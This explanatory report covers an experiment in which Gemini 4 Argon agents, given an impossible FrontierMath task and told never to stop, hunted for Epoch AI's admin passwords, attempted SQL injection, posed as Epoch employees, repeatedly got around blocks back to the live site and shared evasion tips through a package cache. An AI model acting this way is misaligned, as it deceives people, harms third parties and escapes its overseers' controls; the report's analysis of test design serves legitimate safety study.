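# Trajectory Labs' impossible-task experiment on Gemini 4 Argon agents

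## The company, the model and the benchmark

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, gave agents running on Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The correct response was to report that the problems did not exist. Instead, agents probed the real website of Epoch AI, the non-profit research institute that makes FrontierMath. They looked for administrator passwords and sent messages posing as Epoch employees, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a story by the Chinese technology outlet IT Home. Later runs used a copy of the website and then an environment without internet access. The episode became public in mid-November with Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, an incident report covering three events in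 October. Epoch found that the agents had accessed no private data.

### AI agents and propensity tests

A language model by itself turns text into more text. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and feeds the output back, and the model then writes the next command. This continues until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or until somebody stops it. The agent can take steps its user did not have in mind. With a command line and an internet connection, it can send a web server any request that a person could send from the same computer, including requests that amount to an attack.

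Most published tests of AI systems are capability tests, which measure what a model can do. A tester might set up a server with a known weakness, tell the model to break in, and record whether it succeeds. A model that fails only because of a poor prompt would look safer than it is, so testers try to get the best performance they can (they call this elicitation).

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Without telling the model to misbehave, the testers build a situation in which misbehaviour would help with the task, leave an honest course open, and count how often the model takes each. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether Gemini models would sabotage their own safeguards if they had the opportunity. Their earlier work had tested whether the models were capable of scheming, that is, of working covertly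 against the people who oversee them. One of the instruments in the newer work, *Gram* (2026), places agents in 17 simulated work settings, each with an incentive to sabotage.

Urging a model on is good practice when testing the limit of its abilities, but when testing how it tends to behave, the result describes its behavior under that pressure. This applies to Trajectory Labs' findings because the company told its agents never to stop and never to give up.

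Tests of this sort are designed to detect misalignment, which is behaviour that pursues something other than what the developer and user want, or pursues their goal by means they would reject. The October experiment mostly concerns the second kind, although the popular picture of misalignment is the first, a machine with a secret purpose. An agent that poses as an employee to get the answer its user requested is using the wrong method, but it is still working on the user's request, and no hidden goal is needed to explain its behaviour. Trajectory Labs has stressed that it never instructed the agents to break into a website or impersonate anyone, 凤凰网 reports.

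### Trajectory Labs

Epoch's incident report gives the company's name as Trajectory Labs, PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, an American form of for-profit company. Such a company may pay its shareholders dividends, but its charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' financial interests. No outside body has to approve a company's methods before it can use the name, so the name does not certify good conduct. Weiss (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal* about alternative kinds of company, is sceptical of their claimed advantages, including the claim that they free managers to put the public interest first.

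Before October the company had kept a low profile. In a recruitment notice titled *AI Red Teamer*, it called itself a "stealth AI security startup" that worked with leading AI companies. Red-teaming a product means attacking it on its maker's behalf to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Applicants needed a record of successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its own restrictions, against systems such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The application included a game in which candidates had to jailbreak a frontier model. Another notice, on Effective Altruism's opportunities board with a deadline of 18 November 2025, offered two-month contracts at $50 to $80 an hour for red-teaming the unreleased products of a leading AI lab, which it did not name.

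The company also builds reinforcement learning environments for frontier labs. These are artificial tasks that a model attempts for a score, which the lab uses to train the model. A coding environment, for instance, might contain a broken program and hidden checks that reward a working repair.

Trajectory Labs had experience getting models to misbehave and building practice environments for them, so it is somewhat surprising that its first run touched a third party's website. Labs that hire red-teamers consent to attacks on their own products, but in October Epoch had not hired the company or given any such consent.

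(An office for AI safety researchers in Toronto is also called Trajectory Labs, and introduced itself in *Announcing Trajectory Labs a Toronto AI safety office*. Whether it has any connection with the company is unclear.)

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI collects data on AI models, chips and data centres, and runs benchmarks that track how capable the models are. Developers sometimes pay it to evaluate their systems. Google paid for an evaluation of an earlier model, which Epoch AI published as *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* and kept editorial control over.

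FrontierMath dates from 2024. Scientific American reports that Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, to join the project that September. The project aimed to collect new questions, unlike those in models' training data, and sort them into tiers of difficulty. The first three tiers range from undergraduate level through graduate work towards research, and the fourth is harder. When Epoch first tested several language models on such questions, the best solved less than 2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later set what was then a record, with 29 percent on the first three tiers and 10 percent on the fourth.

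The problems require deep background knowledge and long, exact computation, but each has a short answer, typically a number or some other compact mathematical object. A program can check the answer instantly, so Epoch doesn't need mathematicians to grade long arguments. But short answers are also easy to copy, so a model that has been exposed to the correct one can get full marks without doing any mathematics.

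Epoch has published a few sample problems but keeps most of the questions and answers private because language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. If Epoch posted its problems with their answers, they would eventually end up in training data, and a high score might then reflect memory instead of skill.

Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a separate set of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a system has to prove or disprove a statement written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. When Epoch launched the set, there was no answer key to steal because nobody knew the answers. From here on, "FrontierMath" means the short-answer benchmark, the only one of the two for which a request for "official answers" makes sense.

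The wording of that request helps explain why the agents looked for answers in Epoch's records. A problem's official answer is partly a fact about those records, so an agent could solve a genuine FrontierMath problem correctly and still not know what Epoch had written down. If an agent took the request at face value, Epoch had to hold the answer somewhere, and because Epoch does not publish the answers, an ordinary search would not find them. Besides the administrator credentials, the agents tried to obtain Epoch's evaluation logs, which record how models performed on its benchmarks. Permission aside, the logs were a sensible place to look for an answer key, but Epoch could not have had answers to these particular problems, which it had never written.

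### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a frontier model for coding, office work in large companies and cyber defence, and described it as "rolling out soon". The headline of Riley's (2026) report the same day, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, identified the first users. On 1 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google was starting with selected defenders in what it calls the Fairwind Program, who would work without the usual guardrails. The reasoning behind such schemes is that people who repair software need to find and test its flaws, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use to them.

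Google also said that the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world. The agents in the October runs were built on this model, so they were skilled at finding weaknesses in computer systems, whatever task they had been set.

Kanchwala reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next, and that Google had not confirmed a date for a general launch.

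On 13 October Google followed with a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated only by month. It runs to more than ninety pages and includes an assessment of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", so Google had already looked for the general kind of behaviour that Trajectory Labs encountered.

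Press accounts disagree about when the model came out. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish article on the experiment, gives 13 October as the premiere. According to Google's own pages, the company announced the model on 30 September and published the safety post on 13 October. The Polish date may reflect the start of wider access. Trajectory Labs seems to have treated Argon as a public model, since it later advised other researchers to use sealed environments even when the model under test is publicly available.

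Trajectory Labs ran its agents with the API safeguards switched on. These are the protections Google applies when outside developers send requests to a model from their own software, through an application programming interface (API). The safety report groups safety measures roughly by when they act. Training comes first and shapes what the model will refuse. Other safeguards operate while the model is in use. In systems of this kind, they are commonly automatic filters that screen requests and replies and can block them. After launch, Google monitors how customers use the model and can take action against their accounts.

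Google tested the coverage of its misuse safeguards in two areas, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and their resistance to jailbreaks. Such tests mainly address people who ask for something dangerous. A request for answers to mathematics problems does not look dangerous, and any attack would develop many steps later, in commands the agent writes for itself. Trajectory Labs has since conceded that it relied too heavily on the model's built-in protections and added none of its own. Still, the safeguards make the results more relevant to ordinary use than a test of the Fairwind version would have been.

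Epoch did not independently verify which models took part, GeekWeek notes. It could see the traffic that reached its servers, but it was Trajectory Labs that identified the agents as Gemini 4 Argon. There is no obvious reason to doubt this, since the company was describing its own experiment and the account was embarrassing to it.

### Timeline

- **30 September 2026:** Google announces Gemini 4 Argon. Selected cyber defenders are the first to get access, around 1 October.
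- **13 October:** Google publishes its post on the model's safety and security.
- **October:** Trajectory Labs runs the experiment, and Epoch counts three events during the month. On the morning after the first run, Trajectory Labs tells Epoch about the unauthorised activity, and the two agree to move the tests to a local copy of the website.
- **2 November:** Trajectory Labs suspends all its safety tests, according to GeekWeek.
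- **Mid-November:** Epoch's incident report is online by 14 November.
- **17 November:** 凤凰网 carries the IT Home story, which draws on Trajectory Labs' own published account.
- **18 November:** The story reaches Portuguese readers through Tróia (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon tenta invadir site real durante testes de segurança*, and GeekWeek's Polish article is online the same day.

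## How the test was set up and what it could measure

Trajectory Labs described the experiment in a blog post on 13 November, the same day Epoch published its incident report, according to Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026). 凤凰网 carried IT Home's summary of the post, and Punto Informatico's Italian article, *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, relied on a story by the security news site BleepingComputer. The two news accounts agree on the outline of the test but not on the number of agents.

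### The prompt and the tools

Punto Informatico reports that the test took place in late October. Google had opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, so by the time of the test Trajectory Labs could use the model through the API like any other customer.

The test also left the API safeguards on, which is unusual for tests that end in attempted break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. As is standard in such evaluations, those models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes with its released models. The testers had also told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. Trajectory Labs' task was unrelated to hacking.

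The agents had to supply the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems, none of which exists. The figure of ten comes from Punto Informatico. The agents were also told NEVER to give up and NEVER to stop, according to GeekWeek, which gives the instruction in Polish, partly in capitals. 凤凰网 and Neely report the same two elements, but none of the three prints the full prompt.

GeekWeek adds that the agents received this instruction repeatedly. The prompt may have contained the words several times, in which case an agent could have ended its run by replying that the problems did not exist. Or the software may have sent the words again whenever an agent tried to finish, so that an honest report of failure would have brought another order to continue. The press coverage does not establish which happened or mention any separate way for an agent to report that a task was impossible.

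Trajectory Labs has said that it never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, which doesn't mean that it told them not to. Neither 凤凰网 nor Punto Informatico mentions a prohibition in the prompt. Punto Informatico says in a subheading that the agents ignored their instructions, but the restrictions it then describes are the model's own protections against misalignment. The only firm instruction reported in the press was to keep going, and the agents followed it.

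If testers leave a prohibition such as "do not access private systems" out of the prompt, they learn what limits the model observes without a reminder, rather than whether it obeys a stated rule. This is closer to ordinary use, since people who ask an assistant for information rarely think to tell it not to break into private systems. But leaving the prohibition out also makes borderline behaviour harder to judge.

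The coverage does not list the agents' tools either, though their actions reveal some of them. The agents could load pages from Epoch's live site and send data back to it. Trajectory Labs, but not Epoch, had given them permission to search the site for the answers. In the later runs they also looked up network addresses and stored messages in a cache of software packages, which suggests they had a command line or something like it, not just a browser. It is unclear how long each agent could run or how much computing it could use.

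### Forty agents or eighty

Punto Informatico reports that the researchers used 80 agents, and its wording attributes the attempted break-ins to all of them. 凤凰网, citing Trajectory Labs' report, says about 40 agents probed Epoch's site.

Both figures may be right. The simplest explanation is that 80 agents started and about half of them went on to probe the site. But the company might also have run 40 agents against the live site and others later, or one of the outlets might have made a mistake. This matters a great deal for the result, because the 40 agents could be half of those tested or all of them. It is also unclear whether each agent received all ten problems or just one.

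### Why researchers set impossible tasks

If Trajectory Labs had asked for the answer to one of the sample problems that Epoch has published, a competent agent would have found it quickly and stopped. Its run would not have shown what it does when honest methods fail. Solvable tasks make it hard to measure a model's propensity to use dishonest methods, because the better the model is at the task, the less often it has a reason to use them.

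No agent can succeed at an impossible task, however good it is at mathematics, so a difference in behavior between two models can't come from one of them solving the problem and stopping early. An agent soon runs out of honest options, and whatever it does after that is visible as persistence. Other researchers have built impossible tasks on the same principle.

Problems that do not exist have another advantage over real problems with secret answers. If an agent submits the correct answer to a real problem, the testers have to work out whether it solved the problem or found the answer key. In this experiment any answer is false, so the testers can identify an invented answer without consulting a mathematician.

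An agent could hardly prove that the task was impossible. If it found no trace of a problem on the website, it could not tell whether the problem was fictitious or merely unpublished. The right response is the same either way, because an outsider has no legitimate route to an unpublished answer. But an agent that attacked a website would not have known that what it was looking for was not there.

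A larger problem is that the order never to stop, read literally, ruled out the correct response. An agent could obey it and still behave decently only by searching public pages indefinitely. So the test measured how the model handles a conflict between an explicit order and unstated limits, rather than how it behaves when a task merely turns out to be impossible. This conflict matters because a model that works unsupervised needs to understand that people who say "never give up" don't mean it as permission to break the law.

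### One request, five responses

As an illustration, imagine that a user asks for the official answer to FrontierMath problem 9,041, and that Epoch has never written a problem with that number. An agent could respond in any of these ways, ordered roughly by how far they go:

1. It replies that it cannot find problem 9,041, that the number may be wrong, and that Epoch does not publish most of its answers anyway.
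2. It keeps searching public pages, such as Epoch's website, research papers and forums. This uses up computing time and puts some load on other people's servers.
3. It makes up an answer. A bare number like 1,728 would look plausible, and the user would have no easy way to check it.
4. It looks for information that Epoch has not made public, for example by guessing the addresses of hidden pages or hunting for an administrator's password.
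5. It attacks a computer system or deceives a person. It might try an SQL injection, which means entering database commands where a website expects ordinary text, in the hope that the server will run them. Or it might write to Epoch's staff under a colleague's name.

Some of the October agents went as far as the last of these. Neither 凤凰网 nor Punto Informatico reports how many admitted failure, used only public pages or invented an answer.

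The order is only rough because making up an answer wrongs the user, while hunting for passwords wrongs an outsider. A user who relied on the false number might well mind the made-up answer more. An agent that made up the answer "1,728" within a minute would never try to access Epoch's private data, so testers who looked only for attacks on outsiders would count it as well-behaved.

Looking for private information also covers a wide range of conduct. Neely's account of the incident includes probing for hidden endpoints, which are website addresses used by software and not normally seen by visitors. Curious people try such addresses too, and a server that returns a page to anyone who requests it isn't restricting access to that page. Trying out passwords is more serious, because a login form shows that the owner wants to keep people out. If the "about 40" agents who probed the site include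 some that only guessed at addresses, the figure makes the agents' conduct seem worse than it was.

### Who decides what counts as malicious

The experiment was meant to find out whether agents would turn to malicious means. "Malicious" normally implies an intent to harm, which a log of commands cannot establish. Press reports describe the aim in milder terms. 凤凰网 says the company wanted to see whether the model would break through safety limits to finish the task, while Punto Informatico says it wanted to see whether agents would respect their restrictions. Neither outlet reports how Trajectory Labs defines "malicious".

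A month earlier, Google had decided that a Gemini model's intrusions into three real companies' websites were not misalignment. The model guessed credentials and got into the sites in May, during a cybersecurity test run by the outside firm Irregular, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge and the Wall Street Journal. Google called it "mistaken identity", since the model had taken the sites for part of the exercise and stopped in all three cases. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had "acted appropriately". She did not name the organisations, according to the AFP report in Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (2026), so outsiders cannot ask those organisations whether they agree.

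By Google's standard, then, whether guessing a real company's password counts as misalignment depends on what the model believed at the time and what it did once it realised its mistake. The same defence would be hard to make for the October agents, because their task was to find answers to mathematics problems and they had no hacking exercise to confuse with the real world.

The British government's AI Security Institute puts more weight on the limits a model has been given. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes keeping within those limits. The definition works best when the limits are stated. If Trajectory Labs' prompt stated none, anyone applying the definition has to rely on limits obvious enough to leave unstated. A frontier model can reasonably be expected to know that it should not break into a website or pose as an employee, but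 common sense is a poorer guide to what it may do with hidden addresses.

Epoch owns the site, so it also has a claim to decide where to draw the line, and the title of its report calls the agents' actions attempted exploits. The owner's point of view also suggests the most workable rule, which is that an agent crosses the line when it tries to get past an access control or mislead a person. Testers can apply this rule from the logs without guessing at motives or beliefs. Opening an unlinked page doesn't break the rule, but password hunting, SQL injection and impersonation do. An invented answer also breaks it because it misleads the user, though few people would call that malicious.

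### What the design could show

A test like this can show that a behaviour occurs. If one agent attempts an SQL injection with the API safeguards on, the safeguards do not always prevent such attempts, and showing this requires no control group. For a model with very many users, that alone is useful to know, because even rare behaviour will occur somewhere.

It is harder to tell how often agents misbehave. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom draw on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao to describe a similar problem with AI's successes in mathematics. People announce the successes and not the failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". Reports of misbehaviour have the same gap, because agents that attack something make the news and agents that give up do not. Total numbers of requests or messages can't replace a count of agents, because a single agent can send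 thousands.

AISI did report the number of attempts for an incident in its own cybersecurity tests in July. The institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 evaluation attempts, according to a passage Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. That is about 16 percent of attempts, if none produced more than one instance.

A meaningful rate also has to count only the runs in which the agent could have misbehaved. After finding its incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Four in 481 million is a very low rate, but the first scan flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts for signs of internet access, and in most of the others the model probably had no opportunity to attack a real website.

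If 80 agents had access to Epoch's site and 40 probed it, the rate would be 50 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. That margin assumes the agents acted independently, but in the later runs some agents passed tips to one another. If one agent's discovery leads ten others to probe the site, those eleven agents are closer to one observation than to eleven.

The rate also depends on how long the testers let the agents run. An agent ordered never to stop has no natural finishing point, and the longer it runs, the more chances it has to try something improper. A result of half the agents within an hour would be more alarming than half within a week. FrontierMath Erdős gives every model the same budget of $300 per problem, so its scores are comparable, but the press coverage of this experiment gives no time limit or budget per agent.

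The most useful addition would have been a comparison group of agents with the same ten problems, tools and access but no order to keep going. Eighty agents in total would have been enough to detect a large effect. Suppose 20 of 40 agents with the order probed the site, and 10 of 40 without it. If the order made no difference, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. Another group could have received the same order with real sample problems whose answers are public, to check whether the agents probed the site because the task was impossible.

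凤凰网, Punto Informatico and Neely do not mention a comparison group of either kind, a rate per agent, or any scoring rules. News stories often leave out such details, so Trajectory Labs may have had them and even published them.

The result can depend as much on the scoring rules as on a control group. Before the run, the testers need to decide whether opening a hidden page counts, whether a failed attack counts the same as a successful one, and whether an agent that does five bad things scores five or one. They also need a rule for half-truths. An agent that introduces itself to Epoch's staff as "an engineer", without saying who it works for, has not quite impersonated anyone, and two people reading the same log could easily score it differently.

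## The first run, on Epoch AI's live website

Trajectory Labs had told its agents that they could search Epoch's public site for the ten answers. About 40 of them were soon looking for administrator credentials and evaluation logs, according to 凤凰网, which follows the company's own report. Epoch AI's incident report broadly confirms this account. According to its summary, agents probed the site and impersonated staff. Its full title refers to attempted exploits "during a third-party alignment evaluation". An exploit uses a weakness in software to make it do something its owner did not intend.

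### How Epoch noticed and responded

Epoch noticed the activity on its own. Punto Informatico also reports that Epoch had detected the access attempts by the time Trajectory Labs got in touch, so the evidence for the attacks doesn't come from Trajectory Labs alone. Neither outlet explains how Epoch detected the agents. A visitor who keeps requesting login pages or addresses that don't exist stands out in a server's records, because ordinary visitors follow links from page to page.

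Epoch must also have worked out that the visitors were AI agents, because it responded by setting up an "agent hotline" that let them message its staff directly. It probably did not yet know whose agents they were.

The idea of a hotline for AI agents was about a month old. In mid-September, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on a new hotline that encouraged agents to report each other. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного*, describes two. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, built one for agents with restricted internet access. Such agents can often only fetch web pages, so they put their message in the address of the page they request, and the hotline's server reads it there. The other hotline takes reports from people and from agents that can run commands.

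Unlike those hotlines, which are for agents that witness misconduct, Epoch's channel was for the agents whose own conduct was the problem. That makes sense if Epoch wanted to know what they were after, because a server's records show which pages a visitor requested but not why. 凤凰网 reports that the messages helped researchers understand what the agents were trying to do. It does not mention Epoch blocking the agents during these hours, which would have been the obvious alternative.

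### 36,411 requests and 487 messages

Over the next three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages. The averages per agent depend on whether 40 or 80 agents took part, which is unclear from the press accounts.

| | Total | Rate | Average per agent, if 40 | Average per agent, if 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 36,411 | 3.4 a second | 910 | 455 |
| Messages | 487 | 2.7 a minute | 12 | 6 |

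A rate of 3.4 requests a second is not a heavy load for a website. A browser may send dozens of requests to load a single page, one for each image, script and font. Neither 凤凰网 nor Punto Informatico reports that the site slowed down or went offline.

凤凰网 says the 36,411 requests went to an interface that "researchers" had set up in advance, so they were not necessarily attacks on Epoch's website. The interface was probably the hotline, because the article mentions the requests directly after describing it. The wording doesn't quite fit, though, since Epoch opened the hotline in response to the agents and the article mostly uses "researchers" for Trajectory Labs' staff. If the interface was the hotline, the total excludes the probing that first alerted Epoch and any requests to the rest of the site during the same three hours.

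There were about 75 requests for every message, which leaves most of the requests unexplained. Some may have been attempts to find a weakness in the interface itself, but many could have been harmless, such as an agent repeatedly checking for replies. Three agents that each checked once a second for three hours would have sent 32,400 requests, almost nine-tenths of the total.

The averages reveal little about individual agents. With 40 agents, the average is 910 requests each, or one every 12 seconds, but the total would be the same if three agents had run a simple loop and the other 37 had sent about a hundred requests each. The 487 messages could have come from 40 agents writing about a dozen each, or from five agents writing nearly a hundred each. In the second case, 35 agents would have sent no messages and so could not have lied through the hotline.

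Someone has to check each run to count how many agents misbehaved. Epoch may not be able to tell the runs apart in its own records, because agents run by the same company can reach a website from the same network address. Trajectory Labs presumably has a transcript of each run and could publish the count.

### What the agents tried

The evaluation logs were at least a plausible place to find answers. Administrator credentials contain no answers and are useful only for getting into parts of the site that are closed to visitors, so an agent that looked for them was planning at least one further step. The ten problems were fictitious, but Epoch is a working organisation with real passwords and records, and neither the credentials nor the logs were bait.

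Some agents attempted SQL injection, trying to insert database commands into the site. Unlike opening an unlinked page, which might be innocent, this has no innocent explanation. Neither 凤凰网 nor Punto Informatico reports how many attempts there were or how many agents made them.

In some of the messages, agents claimed to be real Epoch employees. This wrongs the impersonated employee as well as the person deceived. The lie is also easy to expose in a small organisation, where the recipient can ask the colleague.

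Other agents falsely said they were engineers when asking for information about the benchmark. This is vaguer than impersonating an employee and harder to check, because there is nobody to ask. It also hides that the sender is an AI system, which is probably what Epoch's staff most needed to know when deciding how to answer.

凤凰网 says only that "some" of the 487 messages were of the first type and "others" of the second, so the two types together might make up anywhere from a few dozen messages to nearly all of them. The rest could be honest requests for help, garbled text and repeats of the same question.

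### Attempts and successes

Epoch states that no private data was accessed in any of the three October events. Since a working administrator password is private data, this implies that the agents did not get one from Epoch. It also implies that the false employees and engineers did not persuade anyone to hand over the logs.

Epoch has an interest in reassuring people about its security, particularly because the value of FrontierMath depends on keeping the answers secret, but it also has the best evidence. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had much less evidence for *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, which they wrote for the research organisation Transluce. They found traces of AI agents in the stored data of a Portuguese web archive and a service that scans web addresses. The traces included a basic SQL injection attempt against the US Department of Education's collection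 of civil rights data, and a failed hacking attempt against Library and Archives Canada. They identified no case of agents reaching non-public information, but this finding covers only those two datasets. Epoch can examine its own server records, so its finding is stronger, provided that those records are complete.

The government cases also show that AI agents had attempted SQL injection before October. The agents that Cable and colleagues traced used aggressive methods but appear to have been seeking data that was already public, whereas the agents at Epoch tried to get material that the owner had deliberately withheld.

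It matters a great deal to Epoch that the attempts failed, but this matters much less for a propensity test. An agent that tries an SQL injection has made the same choice whether the site is well or badly defended, though the attempt only succeeds on the badly defended one. The lies don't depend on the defences, because an agent that writes to a stranger under a false name has tried to deceive someone, whether or not the stranger believes it.

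The failures are also poor evidence that the model is bad at breaking into websites. Google was promoting Argon for its skill at finding software flaws, and a few crude attempts made while looking for mathematics answers don't measure that skill. Epoch's site may not have had the kinds of weakness the agents tried to exploit.

### Did the hotline change the agents' behaviour?

Trajectory Labs had designed a test in which agents interacted with a website. Partway through the run, Epoch added people to the site, so the agents could now lie to a person. Epoch had good reasons for the change and no duty to protect another group's experiment.

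All the impersonation 凤凰网 describes took place in messages sent after the hotline opened. The hotline made it much easier for the agents to write to Epoch's staff, though they might have found another way, such as an ordinary contact address. Without the hotline, the agents might have used far fewer false identities, or none.

Still, the hotline gave the agents an opportunity to lie without giving them a reason to. An agent could just as easily have written that it was an AI system, that its user wanted the official answers to ten problems, and that it could find no trace of them. Epoch's staff could then have replied that the problems did not exist, which the agent could not learn from the website alone and could have usefully reported to its user. At least some of the agents chose deception instead. The hotline makes the impersonation somewhat weaker evidence of how often agents lie, but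 it is still just as good evidence that they sometimes do.

Whether anyone at Epoch answered matters for interpreting the messages, but the press accounts mention only those the agents sent. Any reply would have become part of the model's input, so a question such as "who is asking?" would have made a cover story more likely from an agent inclined to invent one. A refusal might have led an agent to try a different story, especially if it had orders never to give up. If Epoch stayed silent, many of the 487 messages may have been the same few requests sent again.

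How worrying the lie is also depends on how Epoch presented the hotline. If Epoch openly labelled it as a channel for AI agents, claiming to be an engineer or a colleague was absurd, since an Epoch employee would hardly use it to ask for Epoch's own files. That would suggest the agents were willing to deceive but weren't thinking very hard about how. If the hotline looked like an ordinary internal contact form, the lie made more sense and is more worrying.

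A Google DeepMind study summarised by Сизов suggests that agents can use a channel like this in different ways. The researchers gave 100 agents a series of mathematics problems. After one agent found a loophole, cheating spread through the group, which "solved" 34 extremely hard problems in 27 minutes. But about a quarter of the agents turned against the cheats. They checked the fake proofs, warned other agents and complained to the organisers, and eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. Some agents that could not get support used a software fault-reporting tool for their own purposes.

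The DeepMind agents repurposed something else as a reporting channel. The agents on Epoch's website already had a way to contact staff, and some used it to ask for benchmark information under false names. Neither 凤凰网 nor Punto Informatico mentions an agent using it to report what the others were doing. The comparison is loose, because the DeepMind agents were in a group where some were visibly cheating and, as far as the coverage shows, they had not been told never to stop.

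The search for credentials and logs is the clearest evidence from the first run because it began before Epoch had done anything, so the hotline cannot have prompted it. It is less clear when the SQL injection attempts happened. 凤凰网 mentions them after the messages, and Punto Informatico lists them between the credential search and the impersonation without giving times.

### The next morning

Trajectory Labs contacted Epoch the following morning to report the unauthorised attacks. The press accounts do not give the time or means of contact, or establish whether anyone at Trajectory Labs was watching while the agents ran. If someone was, it is hard to see why the agents were able to continue for three hours after Epoch opened the hotline.

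Epoch already knew that agents had been trying to get in but had no explanation. Trajectory Labs could tell it whose agents they were and what they were looking for. The two organizations then agreed to continue the experiment on a local copy of the site.

The explanation included the model's name, which Epoch did not independently verify, according to GeekWeek. A website can't reliably identify the model behind a request. The request arrives with a network address and usually a label naming the software that sent it, but the sender can change the label. Asking the agents through the hotline would not have confirmed the name either, because language models are sometimes wrong about which model they are, and some of these agents were already lying about who they were.

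Google is better placed to check which model the agents used, since every request to its API passes through its systems. Punto Informatico reports that Google knows about the test, but neither Punto Informatico nor 凤凰网 quotes the company as confirming that the agents ran on Argon. If Trajectory Labs had misidentified the model, or had mixed in agents running on another one, the requests, the false names and the attempted attacks would still have happened, but they would be evidence about a different model.

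## The later runs, on a copy of the site and without internet access

After Trajectory Labs reported the attacks, Epoch allowed it to continue testing on a local copy of the site, Punto Informatico reports. Trajectory Labs had lacked Epoch's consent during the first run, and the new permission covered only tests that stayed on the copy.

### What the copy changed

Trajectory Labs ran the local copy of Epoch's website itself, so any attack would hit its own system. Agents could still search the copy for the ten answers. Trajectory Labs could also log every request and match it to the agent that sent it, whereas Epoch held the server records from the first run.

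The testers deliberately made at least one version of the copy vulnerable. Epoch's real defences had held, so the first run could only show what the agents attempted. A site with planted weaknesses also shows what an agent does after an attack works, such as whether it stops or takes a password and logs in. The success rate means little, though, because the testers decide how easy the attacks are.

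In the first run, the hotline connected the agents to Epoch's staff, but the press accounts mention no hotline or impersonation on the copy. The agents there probably had nobody to write to, and if so, the lack of agents posing as employees in the later runs doesn't mean they had become more honest.

The agents still had internet access, and the test environment redirected their requests for Epoch's site to the copy. It is unclear whether the prompt mentioned the redirect. If Trajectory Labs reused the original prompt, the agents still had permission to search Epoch's public site and no reason to expect a copy.

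### Back to the live site

Some agents worked out that the site was a copy, found the real one and connected to it despite the redirection. Trajectory Labs blocked the route they had used, and agents found another. The company then changed its network settings to forbid direct connections to Epoch, but one agent still obtained content from the site. 凤凰网 and Punto Informatico give the same order of events, and Punto Informatico adds that the content this last agent obtained was public.

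Three barriers failed in a row. Each blocked the routes the testers knew about but left the rest of the internet open, so an agent needed to find only one route they had overlooked.

The two articles describe agents reaching the live site again and reading its pages. They don't mention new SQL injection attempts or searches for passwords there. Reading public pages does Epoch little harm, but the tests were still reaching its servers after it had agreed with Trajectory Labs that they would be moved off them.

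Whether the agents knew they were getting around a restriction depends partly on what the blocks looked like to them. A blocked connection can look just like a server that is down, and looking for another way to reach a public page is ordinary troubleshooting. But some networks return a message that the connection is forbidden, and an agent that carries on after reading one is knowingly evading a restriction. It isn't clear from the coverage which kind of block the agents met. Repeated evasion looks more deliberate only if the same agents ran into several blocks, since an agent started afresh after each change would have had no memory of the earlier ones.

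The press accounts don't date the individual runs, so matching them to the three October events in Epoch AI's report takes some inference. The first event is presumably the first run. The isolated run can't be one of the three, since its agents had no connection to Epoch's servers. That leaves the returns from the copy to account for the other two events, but the press describes three returns (the original one, the one after the first block, and the single agent's after the stricter settings). Epoch may have counted the first two together, or it may have left out the last because it involved only one agent reading public pages.

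The events Epoch counted had ended by 31 October. Punto Informatico dates the test to late October, so agents probably returned to the live site within days of the agreement to leave it alone.

### The message board

Technical analysis showed that agents had turned a cache of software packages into something like a message board, 凤凰网 reports. Such a cache keeps downloaded software so that it doesn't have to be fetched again. Because several agents could use the same one, an agent could leave text there for others to find. They exchanged ways of getting around restrictions and exploiting weaknesses. (On a far larger scale, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Redwood Research.)

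The board is worrying because of its content, and perhaps also because the agents improvised it in a place meant for something else. Leaving notes for other agents isn't misconduct in itself, and developers often give teams of agents a shared file for this purpose.

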